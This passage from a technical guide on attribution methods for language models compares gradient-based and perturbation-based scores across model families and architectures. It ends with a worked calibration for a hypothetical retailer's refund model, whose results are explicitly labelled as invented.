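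Gradient norms may therefore overrate the first token, which would fit Basu and Chakraborty's finding that the top-scored word was often a function word at the start of the sentence. But Chen and colleagues measured gradients of the training loss just after the normalisation in each layer. During backpropagation into the residual stream, normalisation divides the gradient by roughly the size of the activation, so massive activations shrink it again. In most layers, the residual stream's gradient changed little. A separate measurement would be needed to show whether the excess gradient reaches the token embeddings and how large it is there.

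Perturbation methods could also misjudge the first token. If a researcher deletes it, the next token moves into first position and becomes the attention sink. If the researcher replaces it with a zero vector in a model without bias terms, that position stays at zero and can no longer attract attention in the same way. Heads that attended to it must then spread their attention over the other tokens. These two forms of occlusion could therefore give the same token very different scores.

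The token that becomes the attention sink differs between model families. Llama and Gemma normally put a marker at the start of every text, and researchers can leave that marker out of the ranking. Qwen 2.5 adds no such marker to plain text, so the first real token becomes the sink.

Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed in one choice at a time. The table gives the largest activation and the share of heads with a sink for each model.

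| Change to the standard model | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalise each block's output | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but normalise inputs only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 |
| Head dimension of 32 instead of 128 | 27.9% | 829 |
| No weight decay in training | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| 200 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion | 63.3% | 1,848 |

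Changing the normalisation reduced the largest activation by a factor of up to 41 but barely affected the sinks or the model's accuracy at predicting text. The models in the last two rows have the same architecture as the one in the first, so training choices alone can also change these internals considerably. Baroni and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. Without LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector fell from about 3,600 to at most about 500, while the share of heads with a sink fell only from 55 to 45 percent.

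Gradient concentration depends on more than the sinks. Chen and colleagues trained a 0.3-billion-parameter model with a change that shrinks the gradients flowing through small value vectors, which are typical of sinks. The sinks remained, but the first token's gradient fell from 40 to 6 times the average of the other early tokens. Two families with equally strong sinks could therefore have quite different gradients at the first token. Neither study scored input tokens with an attribution method, so sinks are a plausible but untested cause of disagreement.

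### Query-key normalisation and logit caps

Qwen3 and Gemma 3 normalise queries and keys inside each attention head, as well as normalising before the block. The product of two normalised vectors has $k=0$, even if the program freezes the normalisation before the block. Gradient × input through the attention scores then sums to zero again, and halving the product does not help. A correction that worked on Qwen 2.5 may therefore need an extra rule on Qwen3 that also freezes the normalisation inside the head.

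This kind of normalisation does not necessarily remove massive activations. In Sun and colleagues' training runs, the model that normalised inputs only for queries and keys had very small activations, but it also normalised block outputs. Qwen3 8B keeps the standard normalisation before each block, and 99.9 percent of the tokens in its vocabulary produce massive activations when they come first.

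Gemma 2 limits its output logits to between −30 and 30 by replacing each raw logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$. For a single logit, the cap multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, so it can't change the ranking of tokens under gradient × input or the gradient norm. It can change the ranking for a difference between two logits, because it scales their gradients by different factors. If the raw logits are 20 for the predicted answer and 10 for the runner-up, the slopes of the cap are 0.66 and 0.90. A token that raises both raw logits by the same small amount then lowers the capped difference, so it appears to favour the runner-up.

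Occlusion is also affected, because the cap is part of the model. The two methods diverge only when removing a word moves a logit far enough for the slope to change, which is the same curvature problem as before. But the cap can still distort comparisons between families, since it compresses logit differences in Gemma 2 and Llama has no such cap. Gemma 2 also caps its attention scores, at 50. Gemma 3 replaced that cap with query-key normalisation, so the design differs even within the Gemma family.

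### Tokenisers

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Llama 3 has about 128,000 and Qwen 2.5 about 152,000. Larger vocabularies usually split fewer words. Suppose one tokeniser keeps "dreadful" whole and another splits it into "dread" and "ful". If a sentiment classifier can identify the word from "dread" alone, or infer it from "ful" and the rest of the sentence, removing either fragment changes the output little. Both fragments get low occlusion scores, while the whole word gets a high score in the other model. IG could still give the two fragments a high total, as it did for the redundant features in $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$. The model that keeps the word whole would then appear to have better agreement between IG and occlusion, although both models rely on the same word.

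Summing gradient norms can favour longer examples in a prompt and words that the tokeniser splits, which are often rare words and names. Signed scores are less sensitive to this, because summing gradient × input over a word's fragments gives the linear estimate of the effect of removing them together.

Deletion tests depend on the tokeniser too. Removing the top 10 percent of tokens might remove ten whole words in one model and fragments of fourteen words in another. Spreading scores over characters, as *ABLE* does, makes the final scores comparable but cannot undo the effect of removing fragments separately. Treating whole words as the units from the start and removing all of a word's fragments at once works better.

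Most tokenisers can also split a word into more, shorter tokens than usual. A researcher could therefore give the same model both tokenisations of a text and measure how much agreement changes. The unusual splits may be somewhat out of distribution, but the weights would be identical, which is impossible when comparing two model families.

### Random seeds

Training the same model repeatedly with different random seeds is a simple way to hold architecture and data fixed. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, or CamemBERT for French texts, 200 times per task. The seed determined the order of the training texts, which neurons dropout switched off, and the starting weights of the classification layer. They kept $m$ models whose accuracies did not differ significantly and used only texts on which these models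 all predicted the same label. They scored the words with layer-wise relevance propagation.

They measured stability by correlating each model's explanation $e_i$ with the average explanation of the other models, $\bar e_{-i}$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{corr}(e_i, \bar e_{-i})$$

In the easiest task, ten-word sentences contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the label. Stability was nearly perfect. Replacing "James" with a random word meant that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, and stability for that class fell to about 0.7 because attribution methods had no specific word to highlight.

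An average over many models is less noisy than any single model, so 0.7 overstates how similar two models are. If every pair of explanations has the same correlation $r$, this measure is close to $\sqrt{r}$ when $m$ is large. A value of 0.7 then means a correlation of about 0.5 between two models. A comparison of Llama with Qwen usually involves one model from each family, so 0.5 would be the fairer benchmark for a task of this kind.

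The stability of explanations depended more on the task than on the class. Explanations were more stable for sorting abstracts into astrophysics and number theory than for sorting French press articles into news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts contain more distinctive vocabulary. The two tasks also differ in language, pretrained model and text length, any of which could contribute to the difference.

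Earlier evidence on seeds is mixed. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) compared two fine-tuning runs of BERT and found that the seed had only a limited effect on relevance scores, though the effect was larger for longer sentences. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) found that CamemBERT models with similar accuracy can yield different explanations for the same prediction, whereas a logistic regression on linguistic features was stable but less accurate. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found on two standard sets of language tasks that seeds can also change the predictions themselves. This is a good reason to compare explanations only on texts where the models agree, as Loncour and colleagues did.

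Changing the fine-tuning seed leaves the pretrained model unchanged, but model families also differ in pretraining, so researchers need models pretrained with different seeds. MultiBERTs provides 25 such models for BERT, and *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten for each of five sizes of Pythia. *PolyPythias* reports that performance and internal representations were largely stable across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) similarly found the same large-scale internal structure in four runs of a small model, although one feature of that structure developed differently in two of them.

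Models with similar internal structure may still have different attributions, since Müller and colleagues found different attributions even among news classifiers with similar outputs. The Pythia seeds would allow a more relevant test. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B had nearly the same residual-stream correlation between attribution patching and activation patching. Repeating the measurement on ten Pythia seeds would show how much this correlation varies by chance, and therefore how large a difference between families must be to exceed that variation. Loncour and colleagues' study cannot provide this range because it used only one attribution method.

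### Why released families cannot separate the causes

The designs of released models come as packages, as this table of typical versions shows.

| Model | Normalisation | Position | Gated blocks | Logit caps | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | LayerNorm after each block | Added vector | No | No | 30,000 |
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm before each block | Added vector | No | No | 50,000 |
| Pythia | LayerNorm before each block | Rotation | No | No | 50,000 |
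| Llama 3.1 | RMSNorm before each block | Rotation | Yes | No | 128,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 | RMSNorm before each block | Rotation | Yes | No | 152,000 |
| Gemma 2 | RMSNorm before and after each block | Rotation | Yes | Yes | 256,000 |

All three families with gates also use RMSNorm and have much larger vocabularies than the rest. If gradient × input agreed better with occlusion in GPT-2 and Pythia than in the other decoders, the gates, RMSNorm or vocabulary size could be responsible. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are almost identical in the table, but they also differ in their training data, and Qwen has bias terms in its queries, keys and values, so a difference between them would not be evidence that vocabulary is the cause.

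Comparing models of different sizes within a family removes some of these differences but adds others. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 by pruning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and training the pruned models partly on the outputs of larger Llama models. Google trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 on the outputs of a larger model, but did not use this method for the 27B version. If attributions differ between a small and a large model in such a family, the reason could be model size or how the developer trained the smaller model.

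Adding more released models to a comparison helps only if they separate architecture and training choices that otherwise vary together. Sun and colleagues' training runs are a better template because their models share a size, tokeniser and dataset and differ in one choice. Several seeds of each version would be enough to test whether, for example, normalising block outputs changes the agreement between gradient × input and occlusion more than changing the seed does.

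## How to choose a method for a new model

A team cannot rely on published comparisons to choose an attribution method for a new model, because the best method changes with the task, the model's size and how the test removes text. The team has to test a few candidates on its own model and prompts. Suppose a retailer uses a new language model to decide refund requests. Each prompt contains a case file of about 2,000 tokens in 40 sentences, and the model outputs "approve" or "refuse".

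### The question and the output

The first step is to decide what question to answer, because that determines which change to the input or the model is the right test. If the retailer wants to know whether the model would still have refused without a certain sentence, it should delete that sentence. If it wants to know whether the customer's postcode affects decisions, it should swap in other postcodes, since a file without one may be unlike the model's usual inputs. If an engineer wants to know which attention heads carry the information, they should use activation patching.

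Next, the team should choose which output score to explain. For a decision between two answers, the difference between their logits works well, because probabilities hardly change when the model is very confident. The team should also specify which features can receive an attribution score, as in Nguyen's attribution contract. In this case, those features are the sentences of the case file, not the retailer's standing instructions or the formatting tokens.

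### Access to the model

Gradient methods need the model's weights, so only perturbation methods work through an API. Many APIs return text without probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log-probabilities on request. One user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, lists an API error indicating that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models.

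If the model returns only text, the retailer can delete a sentence, run the model several times and count how often the decision changes. Ten runs for each version of the file would take 410 runs in total. This would reveal only large effects, because the estimated share of runs in which the decision changes would still have a standard error of up to 0.16. Open-ended answers also need a measure of how much the text has changed. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses two and averages both over three random seeds. One uses a classifier to assess whether the new text implies the original sentence, and the other is the similarity of their embeddings.

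Regenerating the whole output is also safer for an open-weight model that reasons before it answers, because scores for the final answer alone can miss earlier influences.

### Units and baselines

Attribution scores can be assigned to tokens, words, sentences or internal components, and the choice of unit can reverse a conclusion. Basu and Chakraborty measured how much small models' answers to 50 math problems depended on parts of their written reasoning. When they removed tokens, the score was 0.13 for DeepSeek-R1-7B and 0.48 for Qwen3-0.6B. When they removed whole steps, it was 0.80 for DeepSeek-R1-7B and 0.08 for Qwen3-0.6B. The retailer should use sentences, because a clerk can check whether a sentence in the file is true but can do little with a score for half a word.

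Features that carry the same information belong in one unit. For example, Miglani and colleagues suggest grouping the name "Dave" with the pronoun "His", since changing only one produces an odd text. They also allow a distribution of baselines, such as common first names in place of "Dave", so that the score does not depend on one arbitrary replacement.

A gradient method and a perturbation method should share a baseline where possible. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* replaces sentences with end-of-text tokens in its perturbation method and uses the embedding of the same token as the baseline for integrated gradients (IG). Zero vectors worked better than padding tokens as the IG baseline on Gemma 2 2B, but that result covers only one model.

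### Architecture features to look up

The model's documentation or configuration file usually lists the features below. Checking them first avoids running the calibration on a method with a known fault.

| Feature | Possible problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | It can attract attention and large gradients | Keep it in the prompt but leave it out of the ranking |
| Normalisation | Gradient × input scores can cancel | Also test the gradient norm or a corrected backward pass |
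| Gated feed-forward blocks | Gradient × input can count a contribution twice | Use a rule that halves the gradient at each product |
| Query-key normalisation | Scores can cancel again inside attention | Check that the correction covers this step |
| Logit caps | They compress differences between logits | Use logits from before the cap for every method |
| Mixture of experts | The output jumps when experts change | Decide whether the router may choose again |
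| Linear-attention layers | There are no attention weights to block | Delete the text itself |
| Words split into several tokens | Each fragment can get a low score | Remove all the fragments together |
| Quantised weights | Rounding can hide small effects | Calibrate on the version in use |

### What the methods cost

Removing one feature at a time from the retailer's 2,000-token file takes 2,001 forward passes if the features are tokens and 41 if they are sentences, including one pass on the full file. IG with 50 steps needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass if the program computes gradients only for activations, and about twice as much if it also computes them for the weights.

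| Method | Passes for one prompt | Equivalent in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm or gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 to 3 |
| Removing each of 40 sentences | 41 forward | 41 |
| IG with 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 100 to 150 |
| Shapley values for 40 sentences, 25 random orders | 977 forward | up to 977 |
| Removing each of 2,000 tokens | 2,001 forward | 2,001 |

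Here, IG takes two to four times as much compute as sentence removal. It saves compute only if the retailer needs a score for every token. Even then, the retailer could instead remove the 40 sentences one at a time, then remove single tokens only from the two highest-scored sentences. With 50 tokens in each, the second step adds 100 passes, for a total of 141.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) tested this kind of coarse-to-fine search and other ways to save compute. In a decoder, removing a sentence does not change the model's computations for the text before it, so those results can be stored and reused. This should halve the compute, although the measured speed-up was about 1.6 times. When Llama 3.1 70B answered questions about several Wikipedia passages, the effect of removing a paragraph from the prompt correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences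 separately. A paragraph with a low score is therefore unlikely to contain an important sentence, unless another paragraph contains the same information.

Liu and colleagues also used smaller Llama models as stand-ins for the 70B model. When the models scored sentences for the 70B model's own response, the 8B model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the 70B model's, and the 1B model's had a correlation of 0.88. Rai and colleagues found low overlap between sizes of Llama 2, but they compared top words in a classification task. In question answering, a few sentences usually contain the answer, and their large effects dominate a Pearson correlation. A stand-in is best for making a shortlist, which the target model can then score. The 8B model's ten highest-scored sentences included 85 percent of those with unusually large effects in the 70B model.

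### A made-up calibration on 50 prompts

Calibration means running the exact test on a small sample and checking how well each lower-compute method predicts the result. The sample should consist of real prompts with the wording in use, run at the numerical precision in use. The comparison should also include a random ranking to show what a useless method would score.

Suppose the retailer draws 50 case files and removes each sentence in turn, which takes 50 × 41 = 2,050 forward passes. It also ranks the sentences by gradient norm, by gradient × input and at random. For each file, it calculates the Spearman correlation between each of these rankings and the ranking by removal effect. It also checks whether the sentence with the largest removal effect is among each method's top five. The results below are invented.

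| Ranking | Average correlation (95% interval) | Largest-effect sentence in top five (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.62 (0.56 to 0.68) | 47 of 50 (84% to 98%) |
| Gradient × input | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.40) | 29 of 50 (44% to 71%) |
| Random | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.06) | 6 of 50 (6% to 24%) |

The interval for a correlation comes from its spread across files. With a standard deviation of 0.20 for the gradient norm, it is

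$$0.62 \pm 2.01 \times \frac{0.20}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.62 \pm 0.06$$

The retailer set two rules before looking at the results. It would use a low-compute method alone only if the lower end of the correlation's interval was at least 0.80, and would use one to make a shortlist if the lower end of the top-five interval was at least 80 percent. The gradient norm meets only the second rule, and gradient × input meets neither. The retailer therefore uses the gradient norm to pick five sentences per file and removes only those, which takes the equivalent of seven or eight forward passes instead of 41.

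The gradient norm is a sensible shortcut for monitoring thousands of files, but it missed the most important sentence in 3 of the 50 files. For a single disputed refund, running 41 passes is practical. The intervals assume that the files are independent. If the 50 files came from ten templates, the retailer should calculate the interval from the ten template averages, which would probably make it wider.

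### Testing against random sets of words

A ranking can predict single removals well and still fail to pick out a set of words that supports the answer. ICE, the random-set test that Basu and Chakraborty published in March 2026, measures how much of the original prediction survives when only the top-scored fifth of the tokens remain:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

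Here $s$ is the model's score for its original answer, $x$ is the full text and $\varnothing$ is an empty text. In the paper's example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78, "gorgeous seductive" alone 0.72 and an empty text 0.50. The two words therefore preserve $0.22/0.28 = 79$ percent of the prediction. The program repeats this with 50 random sets of words of the same size, and the win rate is the share of those sets that the chosen words beat.

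The p-value is the share of sets, including the chosen one, that do at least as well as the chosen words. If the chosen words beat 46 of 50 random sets, the win rate is 92 percent, but $p = (1+4)/51 \approx 0.10$, which misses the usual 5 percent threshold. Significance is hard to reach with very short texts. Five words contain only ten different pairs, so about one random pair in ten is identical to the chosen one, and the test does not count a tie as a win. For texts this short, it is better to compare the chosen pair with every other pair.

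Comparing against random sets matters because removing almost anything can damage an answer. Basu and Chakraborty compared ICE with plain comprehensiveness in 120 tests on reasoning steps, using ten models accessed through APIs. The results differed in 44 percent of the tests, and in 92 percent of those, the result was positive under comprehensiveness but not under ICE. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on sentiment, comprehensiveness was 0.86, but the chosen steps beat only about 20 percent of random ones.

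The faithfulness verdict can also depend on whether the program deletes the remaining words or replaces them with words from other texts. Basu and Chakraborty required a win rate of at least 55 percent as evidence of faithfulness. For attention weights, switching from deletion to replacement moved 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset across that threshold. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both versions and treating any difference between the results as uncertainty about the explanation. Agreement between the two is reassuring, but both can be wrong in the same way because both create unusual text.

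The test takes far more computation than a single faithfulness score. Comparing two methods with 50 random sets under both versions takes 106 runs per prompt, or 5,300 for the retailer's 50 files. Basu and Chakraborty needed about 15 minutes per model and dataset for 500 texts, each cut off at 512 tokens, on one consumer graphics card.

Their results also show why a general recommendation cannot replace calibration. They advise using attention weights for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but on Llama 3.1 8B, gradients had higher win rates than attention weights under both deletion (97 against 85 percent) and filling (90 against 74 percent).

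### Correcting attribution patching with a few exact measurements

For internal components, exact measurements can improve the cheap estimates as well as test them. GUIDED-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 as a follow-up to Zhang and Wang's work on the errors of attribution patching, uses the fact that many components' errors on one prompt have the same sign. Let $g_i$ be the attribution-patching estimate for component $i$ and $\Delta_i$ its true effect. The method has four steps:

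1. Sort the neurons in a layer by the size of $g_i$, split them into eight equal groups and draw eight neurons from each.
2. Run activation patching on these 64 neurons and take the median $c$ of their errors, $\Delta_i - g_i$.
3. Run activation patching on the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates.
4. Use $\Delta_i$ for the 256 measured neurons and $g_i + c$ for all the others.

Suppose five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.40. The median is 0.03, which suits most neurons, while the mean of 0.10 would overcorrect four of the five.

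The table shows how much lower the average error was than in Zhang and colleagues' baseline, which used the same running time only to measure the largest estimates. The tasks are the indirect-object task, factual completion, and subject-verb agreement.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Indirect objects | Factual completion | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
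| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The gains hold in both families but matter only to someone who needs accurate values for thousands of small effects. On Gemma, the summed error of plain attribution patching was only 1.4 to 1.8 percent of the summed true effects. Measuring the neurons with the largest uncorrected estimates also found nearly all of the ten most important ones.

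Rounding could also produce a shared error, because activation patching subtracts the same original output from every result. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the model's last step in double precision. When they also used the more precise measurements for the correction, the gains were 10 to 25 percent, close to the original 11 to 26 percent. Rounding in that step therefore does not explain the gains, though they did not run the whole model in double precision.

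The sampling method was essential. When the median error of only the largest estimates was applied to the other neurons, the error rose in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and it almost doubled on Gemma's indirect-object prompts. In any calibration, including the retailer's, checking only the top-ranked features does not reveal how wrong the other scores are.

A second version of the method learns each attention head's typical error from 50 prompts and uses it to correct the head's estimated average effect on later prompts. This reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 percent on factual completion in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but increased it by 52 percent on indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias caused the increase, since they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large. Where the correction helped, they project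 that it saves more computation than it uses after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. A project with fewer prompts should measure the important heads directly, perhaps using Zhang and Wang's reliability score to choose which other estimates to check.

### When the methods still disagree

If two methods rank the retailer's sentences differently, the first step is to match their output score, units and baseline, and then how they treat the rest of the model. Huang and Chan, for example, test attributions both by letting the model recompute its attention after a change and by keeping the attention from the original text. Keeping it fixed isolates what the words contribute under the original attention, but the deployed model would recompute it.

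Redundancy is the next possible cause. If the file mentions twice that the customer opened the package, single removal can rank both sentences near the bottom, just as it gives "dreadful" and "awful" low scores in the same review. Testing all pairs of 40 sentences would take 780 runs, so it makes sense to test combinations of only the sentences on which the methods disagree. If there are five, 32 runs cover every combination.

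If the results still conflict, the report should give both and explain what each one measures. For example, it could say that deleting the sentence about the package leaves the refusal in place, while changing it to "unopened" reverses the decision. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference and produce a number that measures neither effect.

### Do short prompts predict long ones?

One objection to this procedure is that teams will calibrate on short prompts, where exact tests are feasible, and then use the result on long ones. Basu and Chakraborty's tests support this concern. Deletion usually gave higher win rates than filling the gaps on short texts, but for most models the order reversed on film reviews. For attention weights in Llama 3.2, the win rate on reviews was 71 percent with deletion and 92 percent with filling. These reviews were at most 512 tokens long, a quarter of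 the length of the retailer's case file. The evidence on gradients is mixed. They did worse than perturbation methods on long contexts in *TracLLM* but remained effective on Ye and colleagues' prompts of 100 short examples.

Gradients are also more attractive for long prompts. A file of 20,000 tokens has ten times as many sentences as the retailer's usual file, and each run takes at least ten times as much compute, so removing each sentence in turn takes about 100 times as much. The gradient method needs only one pass however many sentences there are, so only the compute per run increases.

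The retailer should therefore include some of its longest prompts in the calibration sample and report results separately by length. To limit the number of runs, it can split a 20,000-token file into 40 sections and remove one section at a time, which again takes 41 runs. If the two highest-scored sections contain ten sentences each, scoring those sentences takes another 20 runs. Assuming the same spread as before, ten long files would give an interval of about ±0.14 around the average correlation, which is narrow enough to detect a large drop but not a slight one. If the gradient norm fails on the long files, the retailer can keep it for short files and use section removal for long ones.

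### Starting points

The first choices below are starting points for calibration, and a new model may overturn any of them.

| Situation | First choice | Check | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| API that returns only text | Remove sentences, regenerate and count changed decisions | Rerun the unchanged prompt to measure random variation | Small effects disappear in the noise |
| API that returns probabilities | Remove sentences and compare log-probabilities | Replace sentences as well as deleting them | A default answer can hide the decisive example |
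| Open weights, a few prompts of ordinary length | Remove sentences, then words in the top sentences | Remove possible duplicates together | Redundant sentences all score near zero |
| Open weights, thousands of prompts or very long ones | Shortlist by gradient norm, then remove | Calibrate at several lengths with a random ranking | The norm does not show whether a word supports the answer |
| Signed scores for every token | A corrected backward pass such as GIM or AttnLRP | Compare with the reversed ranking and with random sets | A new kind of layer may need its own rule |
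| Fine-tuned encoder | Gradient norm | Plant a known shortcut | Some tasks show no lead over random scores |
| Mixture-of-experts model | Removal with free routing | Repeat with the original experts fixed | Gradients miss the jumps between experts |
| Model that reasons before answering | Remove text and regenerate the reasoning | Repeat with several random seeds | Scores for the final answer miss earlier influences |
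| Internal components | Attribution patching, then exact patching of the top estimates | Patch a random sample too | Large patches and cancelling effects |
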